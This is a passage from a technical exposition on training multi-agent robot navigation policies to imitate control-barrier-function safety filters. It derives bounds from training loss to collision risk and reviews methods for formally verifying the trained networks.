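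Policies trained with three agents and two obstacles had no collisions in teams of up to eight agents, and their performance declined gradually in larger teams. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen agents and in 3.3% with twenty. In the circular crossing, collisions appeared with more than twelve agents. Most were with obstacles, where the margin is 0.1 m, compared with 0.2 m between agents.

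### Weighting the labels against the reward

The ratio between the weights $w_d$ and $\beta_d$ matters more than their individual values, because scaling both by the same number changes little except the relative size of the entropy term. The rows below combine two sweeps by Gadipudi and colleagues and are sorted by this ratio.

| $w_d$ | $\beta_d$ | Ratio | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents |
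|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 97.9% | 36.0% |
| 50 | 30 | 1.7 | 96.4% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 94.7% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 3 | 16.7 | 93.8% | 1.7% |

Raising $w_d$ from 10 to 100 reduced collisions in the larger team from 36.0% to 1.3% and lowered the share of goals reached in the training scenes from 97.9% to 93.3%. The increase from 50 to 100 cut collisions from 7.0% to 1.3% but barely lowered the share of goals reached, because the policy was already reaching about as many goals as the labels alone allow.

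The reward is still worth keeping at a low weight. The policy trained with $w_d = 100$ got 99.6% of the sixteen agents to their goals, compared with 92.6% for the policy trained on labels alone, and the collision rates were about equal.

None of the six settings produced a collision in the training scenes, so the designer should choose the weight by testing the policy without the filter in harder scenes.

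## Bounding violations from the training error

The distillation loss is an average over training states, but a collision depends on the policy's action in a single state near a single obstacle. Gadipudi and colleagues connect the two in three steps. The loss bounds how far the policy's actions lie from the filter's labels, that distance bounds the residual, and the residual bounds how far the barrier value $h$ can fall. The last step gives a strong guarantee for agents that control their velocity, but the guarantee is much weaker when only the average loss is known.

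### From the loss to the residual

Let $\pi(x)$ be the actions of all $n$ agents in state $x$, stacked into one vector, and let $y(x)$ be the filter's labels for that state. The label error is the distance between them, $e(x)=\lVert\pi(x)-y(x)\rVert$. While every agent is still on its way to its goal, undoing the distillation loss's division by the top speed $u_{\max}$ and its averaging over agents gives

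$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_q}[e^2]=n\,u_{\max}^2\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}} .$$

The example from here on is a policy that Gadipudi and colleagues trained with local sensing, five velocity-controlled agents and four obstacles. Its loss was 0.012. With a top speed of 2 m/s, the mean squared label error is 5 × 2² × 0.012 = 0.24 m²/s², and its square root is 0.49 m/s.

The next step compares the policy's action with the label in a single constraint $a\cdot u\ge b$:

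$$b-a\cdot\pi=(b-a\cdot y)+a\cdot(y-\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon+\lVert a\rVert\,e .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the label itself breaks the constraint. It is zero for velocity-controlled agents inside the safe set, and at most the filter's slack for agents that control their acceleration. The other term is largest when the whole error points straight at the obstacle. The right-hand side is never negative, so the residual obeys the same limit:

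$$\nu\;\le\;\lVert a\rVert\,e+\epsilon .$$

This is the paper's Proposition 1. The length of $a$ is 1 for an obstacle or a wall and $\sqrt2$ for a pair of robots, because both robots' movements change the distance between them. The proof uses only the label's violation $\epsilon$, so the bound holds for any reference controller and any sensors, even when the label sends the agent the wrong way around an obstacle.

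The inequality is loose. The example policy has a root-mean-square label error of 0.49 m/s but a root-mean-square residual of only 0.05 m/s. Errors along the obstacle's surface or away from it add nothing to the residual, and neither do errors in open space, where the constraint is slack. Some of the label error is unavoidable because the labels depend on what the other robots propose.

### From the residual to the barrier

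A velocity-controlled agent moves by exactly $\Delta t\,\pi(x_t)$ in one step. Distance barriers are convex, so the new barrier value is never below its straight-line prediction. The definition of the residual then gives

$$h_{t+1}\;\ge\;h_t+\Delta t\;a\cdot\pi(x_t)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_t-\Delta t\,\nu_t .$$

With a gain of 3 and steps of 0.05 seconds, this is $h_{t+1}\ge 0.85\,h_t-0.05\,\nu_t$. Each step shrinks the effect of earlier errors by 15% before adding a new one. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

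$$h_t\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\Delta t)^t\,h_0-\Delta t\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,\nu_{t-1-k}.$$

Half the effect of an error is gone after about four steps, and 96% of it after one second. If the residual never exceeds $\bar\nu$, the geometric series adds up to at most $\bar\nu/\alpha$, so an agent that starts in the safe set satisfies

$$h_t\;\ge\;-\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

for any number of steps. This is Theorem 2. A constant residual of 0.05 m/s can therefore lower $h$ to 0.017 m below zero and no further. The table shows the deepest possible crossing for an agent that starts at $h=0$, next to what the same errors would cost if they simply added up.

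| Steps | Deepest crossing (mm) | If errors added up (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2,500 |

The agent beside the flat obstacle can reach the limit. If it always moves 0.05 m/s too fast, its speed is $3h+0.05$, so it stops at $h=-0.017$ m.

A collision requires $h$ to fall more than the margin of 0.075 m below zero, so a residual under 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 m/s at every step cannot cause one. The residual can be larger for short periods. Starting from $h=0$, it can be 1.5 m/s for one step, 0.40 m/s for five consecutive steps or 0.28 m/s for ten without causing a collision. Between two robots, the margin is 0.2 m, which raises the bound for every step to 0.6 m/s.

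The budget grows with the gain, so copying a stricter filter, which has a lower gain, has a drawback. It delays an erring policy's crossing of $h=0$, but for the same residual it lets the policy end up deeper. But the residual also depends on the gain. An agent that overestimates $h$ by 1 cm and otherwise copies the filter perfectly moves 0.03 m/s too fast with a gain of 3 and 0.2 m/s too fast with a gain of 20. In both cases it ends up 1 cm past the boundary, so a higher gain doesn't reduce violations caused by faulty distance readings.

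### What the theorem assumes

The bound requires the agent to move exactly as commanded, start with $h\ge0$ and have $\alpha\Delta t$ below 1. The obstacles must also stand still, because the derivation accounts only for changes in $h$ caused by the agents' own motion. An obstacle drifting towards the agent at 0.1 m/s has the same effect as an extra residual of 0.1 m/s, which is almost half the budget.

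The barrier must also be convex. Suppose an agent has to stay inside a circle of radius 5 m, and $h$ is its distance from the edge. This $h$ is not convex, and a permitted step of 0.1 m along the tangent at the edge ends 1 mm outside the circle. For nonconvex barriers and a safe controller, Yang and colleagues give a bound in which the largest one-step prediction error replaces $\Delta t\,\nu$. In the example, an error of 1 mm per step accumulates to a violation of at most 1/0.15, or about 7 mm.

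The idea is older in continuous time. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) calls a set input-to-state safe if a disturbance added to the controller's action can push the system only slightly outside it, by a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance. For a linear barrier condition, the limit on this distance is also an error term divided by the gain.

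They give an example in which a safe controller lacks this property. The state follows $\dot x=-x+x^2u$ and must stay at or below 2. With $u=0$ the state decays towards zero, so this controller is safe. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through $u$ when $x=2$, the state grows without limit, because the factor $x^2$ amplifies the disturbance more as $x$ grows. In the notation used here, $\lVert a\rVert$ is unbounded in this example. For the distance barriers it is at most $\sqrt2$, so a small error in the action always means a small residual.

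### Why errors compound in other imitation problems

General results on imitation give weaker guarantees. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps for a learner whose error rate $\epsilon$ is known only in the states its expert visits. They also prove a milder bound of $uT\epsilon$ on the extra cost of a learner whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action, followed by expert control, can add to the total cost. It stays small when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps.

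The barrier condition provides such a recovery. When $h<0$, it requires a retreat, so a policy that obeys the condition after an error reverses the error's effect. The effect of one error, summed over all later steps, is at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times its immediate effect, however long the episode lasts.

Counting mistakes makes little sense for velocities, though, because a network almost never outputs exactly the right number. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can approximate a smooth function ever more closely and still be wrong at every point. The error rate is then 1, which makes the older bounds vacuous.

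When they measured errors by distance instead, they found a worse problem. They constructed control tasks in which both the system and the expert damp out disturbances, yet after $T$ steps any smooth, deterministic imitator can have a deployment error about $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a constant and a ceiling. The factor is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. This result applies to every algorithm that learns only from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. If the system can be unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^T$ and no type of policy avoids it.

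The argument can be illustrated in one dimension. Suppose each step multiplies any small deviation from the expert's path by either 1.2 or −1.2. The recordings are the same in both cases because the expert never deviates. A correction of −1.2 times the deviation removes it in the first case but makes it 2.4 times as large in the second. No fixed proportional correction brings the factor's magnitude below 1.2 in both cases, so in at least one of them a deviation of 1 mm grows to about 9 m within 50 steps.

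Velocity-controlled agents avoid this problem because their designer knows how they move. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with such knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. A policy can also be safe without closely imitating the reference controller. For example, a policy that passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the reference controller strays metres from the reference path but may still have no residual.

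But Theorem 2 starts from the residual in the states that the learned policy visits. Training doesn't measure this residual, only the error in the expert's states, which is where the negative results start. The theorem rules out errors accumulating over time, but not a large residual in an unfamiliar state.

Sampling the boundary of the safe set densely is one way to close this gap. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, observe that no trajectory can leave the safe set without crossing its boundary, so expert data near every boundary point are enough to stop a cascade of errors. Their expert is a barrier controller with an extra safety allowance of strength $\varphi$. Let $M$ be the imitator's largest error at the sampled states, $L$ the steepest rate at which its output changes with the state, and $r$ the largest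 distance from a state near the boundary to the nearest sample. For a linear barrier condition, and with a large enough allowance, their result becomes

$$h\;\ge\;-\frac{(Lr+M)^2}{2\varphi\alpha}.$$

The experiments used a simulated pendulum and a simulated car, both steered from camera images. The guarantee needs no assumption about which states the policy will visit, but every quantity in it is a worst case. Dense sampling also takes a lot of work. Halving the spacing between samples doubles their number for a two-dimensional state and multiplies it by eight for a four-dimensional one.

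### Coverage and the collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues work with averages instead, which requires an assumption about coverage. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of the deployed policy's state at step $t$. The coverage constant $C$ is a number such that, for every set of states $E$ and every step in the episode,

$$d_t(E)\;\le\;C\,\mathcal D_q(E).$$

With $C=8$, for example, the deployed policy may visit any region up to eight times as often as training sampled it. No finite $C$ exists if the deployed policy encounters a situation that training never sampled, such as two neighbours closing in from opposite sides.

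Under this assumption, the mean squared residual in deployment is at most $C$ times its value on the training states. A collision at step $t$ requires the discounted sum of residuals in the unrolled inequality to exceed the margin $\rho$. The root mean square of a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the root mean squares, so for this sum it is at most $\sqrt{C\,\mathbb E[\nu^2]}/\alpha$. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known mean square can be large, and it gives Corollary 3:

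$$\Pr(h_t<-\rho)\;\le\;\frac{C\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_q}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}\;\le\;\frac{C}{(\alpha\rho)^2}\Big(\lVert a\rVert\,u_{\max}\sqrt{n\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}}+\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_q}[\epsilon^2]}\Big)^2 .$$

The first form uses the residual, and the second uses only the training loss. Both apply to one constraint at one step. The probability of a collision within $T$ steps is at most $T$ times the one-step bound.

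For velocity-controlled policies trained with their method, Gadipudi and colleagues measured $C$ at no more than 0.83 for obstacles and walls. They measured it as the ratio of the mean squared residuals, which is all the proof needs. This ratio can be below 1 because the training states are mostly near-collisions, where the policy errs more than it does on an ordinary trip. A ratio of probabilities could not be below 1 for every set of states. For pairs of robots, the ratio of the mean squared residuals reached 8.

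### The bound for the five-agent policy

The residual form, with a residual of 0.05 m/s and a budget of 0.225 m/s, gives

$$\frac{0.83\times0.05^2}{0.225^2}\approx0.041,$$

or about 4% per step. Multiplied by the number of steps, this passes 100% after 25 steps, which is 1.25 seconds. An episode can last 1,000 steps, for which the formula gives 41. A probability is never above 1, so the bound has no content for a whole episode. It also covers only one constraint, and five agents among four obstacles have 20 obstacle constraints.

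The loss form does worse. If we take the label violation as zero, it gives

$$\frac{0.83\times 5\times 2^2\times0.012}{0.225^2}\approx3.9,$$

which has no content even for a single step. An obstacle constraint involves only one agent's action, so a version of the bound for single agents can drop the factor of five. If all agents err equally and the same $C$ applies, the result is 79% per step.

Gadipudi and colleagues write that the training loss "certifies the safety of the filter-free policy". The inequality is correct, but it is too loose to certify anything about this policy, which collided in only 0.7% of test episodes. To certify a collision probability below 1% for one obstacle constraint over 1,000 steps, the residual form would need a residual of about 0.0008 m/s, about 60 times smaller than the measured one. The loss form would need a loss about 400,000 times smaller.

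Each step of the proof uses a worst-case bound. Proposition 1 treats the whole label error as pointing at the obstacle, which makes the bound about 100 times looser here after squaring. Markov's inequality holds for any distribution of residuals with the given mean square, and the final multiplication by $T$ treats collisions at different steps as if they never overlapped.

Knowing the distribution of the residual would make the bound much tighter. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability of leaving a safe set under Gaussian disturbances and notes that using more of the distribution's properties can tighten the result. If the accumulated residual in the example were Gaussian with zero mean and the same root mean square, the 4% per step would fall to about four in ten million. But a policy's residual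 is typically zero for long stretches and then large for a moment, so a Gaussian would badly underestimate the risk.

Gadipudi and colleagues obtained $C$ by running each policy without its filter and averaging the residual over windows of 50 steps. That test already measures the residual in deployment and shows how many collisions occur, so the bound cannot replace it. A value of $C$ from one kind of scene is also weak evidence of its value in another.

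Changing the network's inputs could make coverage easier to arrange in advance. In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) train a network whose inputs are the constraint coefficients $a$ and $b$ instead of the robot's state. They show that training points from a bounded set of coefficients are enough, however many dimensions the state has. The controller that the network copies stays strictly inside every limit, which leaves some room for error, but they do not guarantee that the plain network obeys every constraint. The robot still needs to know $h$ to compute $a$ and $b$, so the network replaces only the solver.

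### An audit of 75 policies

Gadipudi and colleagues checked the chain on 75 trained policies, 21 with velocity control and 54 with acceleration control. For each policy, they rebuilt the training states, computed the labels and ran 100 episodes without the filter. Proposition 1 held for all 68 million constraint values they evaluated. The one-step inequality behind Theorem 2 held in all 28 million cases before a first collision. Before each of the 724 collisions of velocity-controlled agents, the discounted residual sum exceeded the margin.

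These checks had to succeed if the proofs and the code are right, so they mainly show that the code has no serious mistake. The correlations are more informative, because no theorem implies that a policy with a lower loss collides less. Across the 21 velocity-controlled policies, the rank correlation (1 if two quantities put the policies in the same order) was 0.97 between the loss and the label error, 0.98 between the label error and the residual on the training states, and 0.88 between that residual and the collision rate. Between the loss and the collision rate, it was 0.86.

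That makes the loss a useful warning sign, but the sample makes the correlation look stronger than it would otherwise. Some of the 21 policies never trained on the labels and did very badly on every measure, and a few such cases are enough to raise it. The correlation may be much weaker among the good policies a designer has to choose between.

The table shows four of the velocity-controlled policies, one of them in two settings. Errors and residuals are root mean squares in m/s. The last two rows each come from a single training run.

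| Policy, agents / obstacles in the test | Label error, training states | Residual, training states | Label error, deployed | Residual, deployed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, local, 5 / 4 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| The same policy, 16 / 2 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 16.3% |
| Distilled, full view, 8 / 4 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 10.7% |
| Soft actor-critic, 3 / 4 | 3.36 | 0.78 | 3.47 | 0.13 | 100% |
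| CBF-RL, 3 / 4 | 4.18 | 0.81 | 3.39 | 0.04 | 22.0% |

Coverage fails in the second row. Training used five agents, and in a team of sixteen the label error rises from 0.49 to 1.70 m/s. Part of the increase occurs because the error is the length of a vector that now holds sixteen actions instead of five. The error per agent roughly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.43 m/s. The residual more than triples, to 0.17 m/s, which is not far below the obstacle budget of 0.225 m/s. No one could have predicted these increases from the training loss, which is the same in both rows.

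The CBF-RL policy has the lowest deployed residual in the table and still collides in 22% of episodes. A residual averaged over whole episodes can be low even when a brief error causes a collision. Suppose an agent exceeds the limit by 0.25 m/s for 15 consecutive steps, starting at $h=0$, and obeys it for the rest of a 1,000-step episode. The 15 steps take it through the margin into the obstacle, yet the root mean square over the episode is 0.03 m/s. CBF-RL policies reached almost none of their goals in this setting, so this one probably spent most of its time away from any constraint, which lowers the average further.

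On the training states, which are mostly near-collisions, the same policy has a residual of 0.81 m/s, sixteen times that of the distilled five-agent policy. The residual on constructed dangerous states is therefore the better warning. A guarantee requires controlling the largest residual along the path, as in Theorem 2, or at least the longest run of large residuals.

### Agents that control their acceleration

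Proposition 1 holds unchanged for acceleration-controlled agents, apart from the slack in the labels. The step from the residual to the barrier is harder, because the action now affects $h$ only through the velocity. Gadipudi and colleagues apply the contraction argument twice, first to the approach speed and then to the distance. For an agent that starts at rest in the safe set, the result is

$$-h_t\;\le\;\frac{\bar\nu}{G}+\Gamma,\qquad G=\alpha_2\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_1^2\,\Delta t).$$

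The first term is small. With gains of 2 and 4 per second, a residual that never exceeds 0.5 m/s² contributes at most 0.057 m. The second term, $\Gamma$, accounts for what happens between control steps and is present even if the policy never breaks a constraint.

It arises because the direction to a round obstacle turns while the agent moves past. An agent that passes at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the obstacle's centre gains clearance by going straight. The constraint therefore permits an extra acceleration of $v^2/d$ towards the obstacle, which is 6.2 m/s² at 2 m/s and 0.65 m. In continuous time the gain in clearance offsets this extra acceleration, but the agent holds its acceleration fixed for 0.05 seconds while the direction changes.

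With the published settings and the smallest obstacle, $\Gamma$ is 0.09 m at a speed of 1 m/s and 0.44 m at 2 m/s. The margin is 0.1 m, so at 2 m/s the guarantee would fail even for a policy with no residual. Even with the largest obstacle, $\Gamma$ is 0.135 m at that speed. $\Gamma$ shrinks roughly in proportion to the time step, but reducing it to 1 cm for the smallest obstacle would require control steps of about 1.3 milliseconds.

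Gadipudi and colleagues found some of this danger in simulation. Agents lost 0.08 to 0.10 m of clearance, nearly the whole margin, in the worst tangential approaches, but none in head-on approaches. The theorem also assumes that the agents' speed is limited and that the velocity cap never takes effect, and training ensures neither. For these reasons, they don't use the theorem to claim safety under acceleration control and rely on tests without the filter.

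In those tests the residual was again more informative than the label error. With sixteen agents, the policy trained on both reward and labels had a label error of 5.09 m/s² and collided in 7.7% of the audit's episodes. The policy trained on labels alone had a slightly larger label error, 5.29 m/s², but collided in only 0.7%. Its residual was 0.29 m/s², compared with 0.50 m/s² for the other policy.

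## Verifying the trained network over a region of states

The audit of the 75 policies evaluated 68 million constraint values, all at sampled states, and a network can break its constraint between two samples. Verification covers every state in a region instead. It takes the trained network with its weights fixed and tries to prove that the residual stays below the budget everywhere in a region $R$:

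$$\nu(x)<\alpha\rho\quad\text{for every }x\in R .$$

For the velocity-controlled agent, the budget $\alpha\rho$ is 0.225 m/s.

### Keeping the policy inside the region

The condition concerns a single step. It gives safety over time only if the next state also lies in $R$, so that the condition applies again. For the velocity-controlled agent, a suitable region is every state with $h\ge-0.075$ m for each obstacle and wall. If the residual is below the budget there, the next barrier value is greater than

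$$0.85\times(-0.075)-0.05\times0.225=-0.075 ,$$

so the agent never leaves the region and never collides.

If the checked region is too small, the system may leave it. Suppose an engineer checks an acceleration-controlled policy only at speeds up to 1 m/s. The policy may pass at every checked state and still accelerate to 1.5 m/s, where the engineer has not checked it. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add a second condition to stability proofs to address this problem. In discrete time, every checked state must lead to a next state inside the checked box. In continuous time, the motion must not point outwards anywhere on the part of the box's surface that the system can reach.

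They also state the barrier condition for a fixed controller, but without a budget, so the residual must be zero. A distilled policy would nearly always fail that test, because its labels lie exactly on the constraint and any copying error towards the obstacle violates the constraint. The budget allows for such errors, but the check must then include states slightly past $h=0$.

Sensor errors lower the limit that the engineer should verify. If a reading of $h$ is 1 cm too large, the limit drops by 0.03 m/s, from 0.225 to 0.195 m/s.

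### Covering the gaps in a grid

The simplest method evaluates the residual on a grid of states and bounds how much it can change between grid points. The bound uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means the residuals at any two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

1. Divide the region into equal cells and compute the residual at the centre of each.
2. Find a valid $L$ for the residual, which depends on the network and on the constraint.
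3. Add $L$ times the distance from a cell's centre to its corner to the residual at the centre. No state in the cell can exceed the sum.
4. If every sum is below the budget, the proof is complete. Otherwise, use smaller cells.

Suppose the worst sampled residual is 0.05 m/s and $L$ is 5 per second. That leaves 0.175 m/s for the change within a cell, so no state may be more than 0.175/5 = 0.035 m from a centre. (The five-agent policy's residual of 0.05 m/s was a root mean square, so its worst value would be higher.)

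For one agent with a fixed goal and fixed obstacles, the state is a position in two dimensions. A square cell with a half-diagonal of 3.5 cm has sides of 4.9 cm, so covering the 10 m arena takes 203 × 203 = 41,209 cells. If the goal can be anywhere in the arena, the policy's action depends on four coordinates. A four-dimensional cube has a longer diagonal relative to its sides, so the same half-diagonal requires sides of 3.5 cm, and the count rises to 286⁴, or about 6.7 billion cells. At the 0.6 ms per action that Gadipudi and colleagues measured on one processor thread, running the policy once per cell takes 25 seconds for the first grid and 46 days for the second.

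The engineer can skip checking cells in open space, because the agent's top speed is 2.83 m/s and it cannot exceed the limit by 0.225 m/s when $h$ is more than 0.87 m. For one obstacle of radius 0.8 m, this leaves about 3,500 cells to check in two dimensions and 560 million in four.

Finding a valid $L$ is harder than counting cells. The speed limit changes by 3 m/s for each metre of approach. At top speed, moving sideways also changes the direction to this obstacle, which can add as much as another 3 m/s per metre. These two effects are perpendicular and combine to 4.2 m/s per metre, before including the network's slope. In a good copy of the filter, the network's slope largely cancels the change in the limit, but a bound that adds separate worst cases doesn't account for this cancellation.

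Estimating $L$ from differences between samples does not give a proof, because the policy may be steepest between them. A policy that switches from swerving left at 0.8 m/s to swerving right at 0.8 m/s across a 10 cm strip has a slope of 16 per second there. Raising $L$ from 5 to 50 multiplies the number of grid cells needed by 100 in two dimensions and by 10,000 in four.

### Propagating bounds through the network

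Bound propagation uses the network's weights to compute a separate limit for each cell. The program alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues describe, uses linear bounds to do this. Most operations in a network are already linear, but some are not, including activation functions such as the rectifier $\max(z,0)$. The program encloses each activation function between two lines that are valid over the cell. It then substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input to get one linear bound on the whole expression. Because the cell is a box, the largest value of this bound is at a corner and takes almost no computation to find.

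A tiny policy shows the steps. Let the agent approach the obstacle head-on at speed

$$s(h)=0.05+3\max(h,0)-3\max(-h,0).$$

This equals $3h+0.05$, so the speed exceeds the limit by $s(h)-3h=0.05$ m/s everywhere. The program has to discover this from the two rectifiers. Take the cell from $h=-0.075$ to $h=0.3$ m. On it,

$$\max(h,0)\le0.8\,(h+0.075),\qquad \max(-h,0)\ge-0.2\,h .$$

Substituting both lines gives

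$$s(h)-3h\;\le\;0.05+2.4\,(h+0.075)+0.6\,h-3h=0.23 .$$

The bound is just above the budget of 0.225, so the cell fails even though the policy is safe. The program splits the cell at $h=0.1125$ m. In the right half, both rectifiers are linear, so the bound equals the true value, 0.05. In the left half, the slopes of the two lines become 0.6 and −0.4, and the bound falls to 0.185. Both bounds are now below the budget, so both halves pass.

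Treating $s(h)$ and $-3h$ as independent ranges would give a bound of 1.175 on the first cell, because it combines the highest speed, which occurs far from the obstacle, with the lowest limit, which occurs close to it. Linear bounds preserve the dependence of both terms on the same $h$. The result also depends on the lower line chosen for each rectifier, which may have any slope from 0 to 1 in the rectifier's input. The example uses the best slope for each cell. With a slope of zero, the left half would still fail, with a bound of 0.275.

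For a full-sized network the procedure has three stages:

1. Search for a violation by following the gradient of the residual from many starting states. If the search finds one, the check ends.
2. Otherwise, bound the whole region at once.
3. If that bound is too loose, split the region and bound the parts. Keep splitting those that fail, and continue to search them for violations.

The program can split either the longest side of a cell or the side where length times the slope of the linear bound is largest. The second choice usually works better. The program processes tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out before every cell has passed, the result is "unknown", which neither proves nor disproves safety.

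Verifiers of this kind work on boxes of states, but the region around a round obstacle is not a box. Li, Zhong and colleagues handle such cases by checking that every state in a surrounding box meets at least one of two conditions. Here, the conditions would be that the residual is below 0.225 m/s or that $h$ is below −0.075 m, where the agent has already collided.

### System and network sizes in recent work

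Most recent proofs concern barrier functions or filters instead of task policies. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified barrier functions that were neural networks. Their method also bounds the network's gradient, since the barrier condition contains $\nabla h$, and it divides the space into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. The method verified all six benchmarks. An older exact solver could finish only two of them, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. The hardest benchmark needed three million regions. The smallest regions were where the barrier function or its condition was close to zero.

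That last finding is a problem for distilled policies, because their labels lie on the constraint boundary wherever the filter is active. The proof also establishes only that the barrier function is valid, meaning that some permitted action satisfies the condition in each state. Safety without the filter requires the student's own action to satisfy it.

In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to verifying a policy. They verified a safety critic $Q(x,u)$ that rates an action as safe when its value is at most zero. The proof must show that after any such action, another safe action exists in the next state. Searching over all next actions takes a lot of computation, so they trained a second network to propose one and checked that the critic always rates the proposed action as safe. The check also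 proves that this second network can keep the system safe without a filter, provided that the first action is safe. However, they trained this network only to minimise the critic's value, not to perform a task.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) applies alpha-beta-CROWN directly to trained controllers to verify that no permitted disturbance can push the state out of a given region. A policy that runs without a safety filter needs this kind of guarantee.

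The last row of the table gives the three-agent policy of Gadipudi and colleagues for comparison. A velocity-controlled agent's action depends on six numbers, which give its position, goal and previous action. Each obstacle in range adds three numbers for its position and radius, and each neighbour adds four for its position and last action.

| Work | Object | Dimensions | Hidden units | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
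| Vertovec and colleagues | Barrier function | 2 to 4 | 64 + 64 to 128 + 256 + 128 | Proof, 1.7 s to 36 min |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | Safety critic | 3 to 6, including the action | 32 + 32 in each of two branches | Proof |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Task policy, 4 obstacles | 26 | 256 + 256 after an attention layer | Samples only |

Each robot can check its own half of a pairwise constraint, so a proof would need to cover one agent's 26 numbers rather than the whole team's state. That is still far more dimensions than in the other rows. The case of a single agent with one obstacle in range has nine dimensions and seems a more realistic first target.

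Learned barriers have been used on real robots without proof that they satisfy the barrier condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a hardware run in which the barrier value briefly became negative and only the physical safety margin prevented a collision. The paper leaves verification of the barrier condition to future work.

### Students that are easier to check

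A designer who plans to verify the student can make this easier by choosing a smaller network, provided that it can still copy the labels well enough to stay within the budget. Every rectifier whose input can have either sign within a cell loosens the linear bound. It also adds a binary variable for exact solvers, so 64 such rectifiers allow up to $2^{64}$ combinations.

A network's structure can matter as much as its size. Li, Hu and colleagues built their critic as the product of two small networks, one taking the state as input and the other taking the state and action, because an action's effect on safety is roughly a product of this kind. The verified safe sets had sizes of 0.47 to 0.69 on four tasks, but were empty on all four with an ordinary fully connected network.

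An older approach replaces the network with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single state variables that ends in an action. A tree cuts the state space into boxes with one simple rule in each, so a solver can reason about it exactly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the method VIPER to train such trees from a neural network:

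1. Run the current tree (the network itself in the first round) and record the network's action in every state reached, as in DAgger.
2. Weight each state by the difference in value between the network's action and the worst available action.
3. Draw a training set according to these weights, fit a new tree and repeat.
4. Keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The weights concentrate the tree's limited detail on states where a mistake does serious harm. VIPER needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score at the video game Pong, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the state could shift before the tree changed its action, which took under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network, a verifier took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

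For balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with three nodes was enough, and a solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stayed up, though only for ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the motion. Continuous control of a simulated running robot took a far larger tree, with 9,757 nodes. That tree earned 4% less return than the network it copied, and Bastani and colleagues did not verify it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot follow the deep ones by hand.

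### A learned filter with a built-in certificate

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, chose a structure that permits a proof for all states and all proposed actions at once. Their filter is a small quadratic program with 4 variables and 30 constraints. Given the state $x$ and a proposed action $\hat u$, it finds a short plan $y$ whose first action $y_1$ is close to $\hat u$:

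$$\min_y\;\tfrac12\,y^\top P y-\hat u^\top y_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad Hy+Wx+d\ge0 .$$

A conventional predictive filter derives $H$, $W$ and $d$ from a model of the system. Yin and colleagues instead learned them by reinforcement learning, penalizing constraint violations and changes to the proposed action. Their network runs ten solver steps, and training passes gradients through all ten.

The certificate tests whether any state in a safe set $\{x: Gx\le c\}$, combined with any proposed action, can lead to a next state outside the set. This is one optimisation problem inside another, because the filter's output is the solution of an optimisation problem. Yin and colleagues replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, the same kind of equations that give the Jacobian of a projection layer. This leaves a single search for the worst violation. The search is not convex, so they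 propose relaxing it to a convex problem that gives an upper bound on the worst violation. If that bound is zero or less, a system that starts in the set stays there forever.

The proof needs the matrices of a linear system, although training does not. It also assumes that the solver has converged, which ten solver steps do not ensure. The safe set must be one that the system can stay in. In the simplest benchmark, position and velocity must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and each step adds the velocity to the position. If both are 0.5, the next position is 1.0 whatever the filter does, so nobody can certify the full range of permitted states, and the designer must first find a smaller set.

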